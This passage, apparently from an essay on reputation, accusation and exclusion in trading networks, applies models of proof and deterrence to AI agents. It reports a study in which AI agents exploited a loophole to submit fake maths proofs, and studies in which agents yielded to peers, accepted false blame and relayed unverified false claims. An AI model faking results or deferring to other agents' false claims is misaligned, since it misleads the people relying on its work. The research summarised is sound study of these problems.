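The traders who decide whether to exclude the courier bear most of the loss from keeping a cheat, but only a small part of the loss from excluding an honest courier. Suppose each of the eleven customers gains 1 from an honest courier and loses 3 to a dishonest one. If they consider only themselves, *W* is 11 and *M* is 33, so they should exclude him once the chance that he is bad exceeds 25%. If they also count what an honest courier would lose if all his customers left, say 88, *W* rises to 99 and the threshold to 75%. One report puts the chance at 31%, so customers who considered only themselves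 would exclude him, while those who also counted his loss would wait for more evidence.

Competition makes this worse for the courier. If another courier is nearly as good, so that each customer loses only 0.1 when an honest one is excluded, the customers' own threshold drops to about 3%. In a network where 1% of agents are bad, an accusation with a likelihood ratio of 3.4 would raise the probability that the courier is bad above that threshold.

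A group has one selfish reason to protect the innocent, which is that agents have less reason to behave well if they may be excluded anyway. Suppose an agent loses *L* if it is excluded. Cheating is unprofitable if the gain from it is less than *L* multiplied by how much cheating raises the agent's chance of exclusion. If one report is enough for exclusion, cheating raises that chance from 2% to 90%, or by 88 percentage points. If two reports are required, the increase is 81 points, so the stricter rule deters cheating slightly less. But if good agents had a 40% chance of exclusion under the one-report rule, the increase would be only 50 points.

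Nicita and Rizzolli (2013) point out in *In Dubio Pro Reo* that, in this simple model, an extra percentage point of either error weakens deterrence equally. They argue that wrongful convictions do more damage once the model allows for people's strong dislike of losses. A single trader has little reason to consider this, since the trader avoids the risk of a bad deal immediately but shares the benefit of better incentives with the whole network.

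### When the rule changes what witnesses report

The calculations so far assume that reporters behave the same way under every rule. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, drop this assumption. In their model, a potential offender has two opportunities to commit an offence, each with its own witness. Witnesses want offences punished, but they risk retaliation, especially if the accusation fails, and some have private reasons to accuse or protect the potential offender. A judge convicts if the accused is likely enough to have committed at least one offence.

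If the punishment is severe, the judge convicts only when both witnesses accuse. The offender then commits at most one offence, so a real victim knows that the other witness probably saw nothing and is less likely to support the accusation. Real victims therefore become more reluctant to speak, reports carry less information, and offences become more common. With more witnesses, the judge requires all of them to accuse, and their combined reports become even less informative.

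This effect could cancel much of the benefit of a two-report rule. If fear of standing alone led each witness to report 60% of offences instead of 90%, the rule would exclude 3.6 of the ten offenders instead of 8.1. The roofer could also cheat one customer in each network and treat the others honestly.

Pei and Strulovici found that reports stay informative if the judge decides each accusation separately on its own evidence. For the traders, this would mean looking for more evidence about the same accusation, such as the delivery slip, instead of waiting for another victim. A milder punishment can also help, because the judge may then act on a single accusation, which encourages victims to speak. In the model, this makes offenders rarer, but those who remain may commit more offences. These theoretical results depend on offenders and witnesses anticipating how the judge will decide.

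### When everyone accepts a cheat

A strong presumption of innocence can cause a cascade of acceptance, the opposite of the cascades that shut out the courier. Suppose traders start with odds of 19 to 1 that the roofer is honest, their private signals are right 70% of the time, and they hire the roofer if it is probably honest. A bad signal lowers the baker's odds only to 8.1 to 1, so the baker hires the roofer whichever signal it gets. The printer therefore learns nothing from the baker's decision, starts from the same 19 to 1, and also hires the roofer. If the roofer is a cheat, about 70% of the later customers get a bad signal, but they all hire it anyway.

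It would take four more bad signals than good ones to make a trader more likely to be bad than good. If customers published their signals as well as their decisions, they would exclude a bad trader after ten customers on average, and they would eventually exclude a good trader about 3% of the time. When they see only each other's decisions, they never exclude anyone.

A high standard of proof can have the same effect without a favourable starting opinion. If traders start at even odds but refuse to deal only when they are at least 91% sure that a target is bad, a single bad signal never leads to a refusal, so again others learn nothing from their decisions. To give targets the benefit of the doubt, a network therefore needs agents to pass on their evidence even when they continue to deal.

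The roofer's customers keep finding out what the roofer is like, so this cascade can last only if the victims do not say what happened or if others look only at how many customers the roofer has.

### Agents that objected to cheating

The agents in the Google DeepMind experiment mentioned earlier, published in September 2026, did share such evidence. Сизов (2026) describes the study in *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*, an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. After one of the 100 agents found a loophole, the group "solved" 34 extremely hard mathematics problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents turned against the cheats. They checked the fake proofs, warned their peers, called for boycotts and complained to the organisers. They eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. When they could not get support, they alerted people through a tool meant for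 reporting software faults.

The article mentions no case of the objectors accusing an honest agent, but it doesn't count mistaken accusations, so it doesn't show how accurate they were. Their task was easier than judging a courier for two reasons. Cheats made up 14% of the group instead of 1%, so if a reporter flagged 90% of bad agents and 2% of good ones, 88% of the agents it flagged would be bad. Other agents could also check a suspicious proof themselves, so getting a second opinion took little effort.

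Waiting ten minutes for that opinion would still have allowed about 13 more false solutions, at the average rate of 34 in 27 minutes. A network could limit this harm by holding back the suspicious proofs during the check, without yet excluding the agents that wrote them.

### Resisting bad advice and accepting good advice

Designers can also try to make each agent less likely to follow the others. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the drawbacks of this in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They gave 23 open-weight models questions to answer alone, then told each model that its peers had all given a different answer. *Resistance* is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong. *Receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right.

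Without any safeguard, the models adopted their peers' wrong answer in place of a right one on 22.8% of questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on 71.0% in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions that still required an immediate answer. Every instruction that clearly increased resistance also reduced receptivity. The table shows the changes on MMLU, in percentage points, for two of the instructions and for a sixth method that had models reason through the question first.

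| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change the answer only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason first, in subjects where a model can work out the answer | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reason first, in subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

Reflection reduces total mistakes only if cases where the model is right and its peer is wrong are about twice as common as cases where the model is wrong and its peer is right. In a network where most warnings are accurate, reflection could do more harm than good. Qu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they asked four small models to reconsider.

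Reasoning improved both measures in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where it gave the models evidence that did not come from their peers. It did not help with recall, and on very hard science questions the models gained resistance only by losing receptivity. An accusation about a missing parcel is closer to a recall question, because reasoning cannot reveal where the parcel is. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up information or using a tool would help in such cases, but did not test this. For the traders, a tool that fetches the delivery record would be a better safeguard than an instruction to be sceptical.

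One correct dissenter among wrong peers reduced conformity by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, but a dissenter that gave a different wrong answer made no clear difference. The peers in all these tests were scripted, and each condition used only one wording, so live discussions might turn out differently.

### When the accused accepts the blame

A hearing protects an innocent agent only if the agent defends itself. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents on tasks that the same agent or an earlier one had completed correctly. The agent then encountered a message or file containing a false claim that the work had caused a problem. It had evidence supporting the work but could not access the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

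Agents accepted the blame in between 3.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 68.7% (Qwen3.5-9B), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.0%. A confession from some models is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Suppose guilty agents accept the blame 80% of the time, innocent agents do so at the rates above, and the chance of guilt after one report is 31%. A confession would raise that chance to 91% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only to 47% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35% for Qwen3.5-9B.

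Mao and colleagues also told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check. Across two models and four software environments, this reduced the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work from 41.9% to 13.2%. But an agent with this instruction might also reject a justified complaint about faulty work, just as the more resistant models rejected good advice. The tests could not detect this because every accusation in them was false.

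### Offenders who exploit lenient rules

An excluded agent may be able to return under a new name, which researchers call *whitewashing*. If newcomers receive full trust, the roofer can steal a deposit and start again with a new account. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* describes a convention that prevents this by making newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned a good reputation.

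Honest newcomers bear most of this cost. If a theft brings in 5 and a new name costs 1, the dues must be worth at least 4 to make cheating and returning unprofitable. If nine of every ten newcomers are honest, those nine together lose at least 36. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where agents can change identity and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues.

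*Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) found that giving newcomers a higher starting reputation improves a community's overall welfare but also makes whitewashing (returning under a new name) more attractive. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) suggests choosing the highest starting reputation at which members would still lose more than they gain by taking a new name.

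Exclusion can also achieve less when agents can easily take new names. A cheat who can return as a newcomer never has to accept worse treatment than a newcomer gets. Anything harsher mainly affects agents that keep their names, including an innocent courier whose old customers know him by his name. Letting excluded agents back on the same terms as newcomers therefore gives cheats little that they could not already get by changing names.

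Offenders can also exploit a network's concern about slander. The roofer can answer each complaint by claiming that a rival invented it, and AI agents may be too ready to believe such claims. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents arranging people's schedules changed earlier commitments because another agent claimed that something had been cancelled, sometimes after recognising that nobody had verified the claim. The agents refused direct requests to lie but passed on false information that their owners had given them as fact. The roofer's agent could therefore unknowingly repeat a false story about a rival.

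Punishing every accuser whose report turns out to be wrong would discourage honest witnesses. In the network of 1,000, a careful reporter makes about two false reports for every true one, so a claim that a report is mistaken will often be correct even when the reporter is honest. An accuser's record over many dealings is more informative than a single mistake. Out of fifty good agents, an honest reporter flags about one by mistake, while someone who accuses everybody flags all fifty. However, this record would not expose a rival who lies about only one target.
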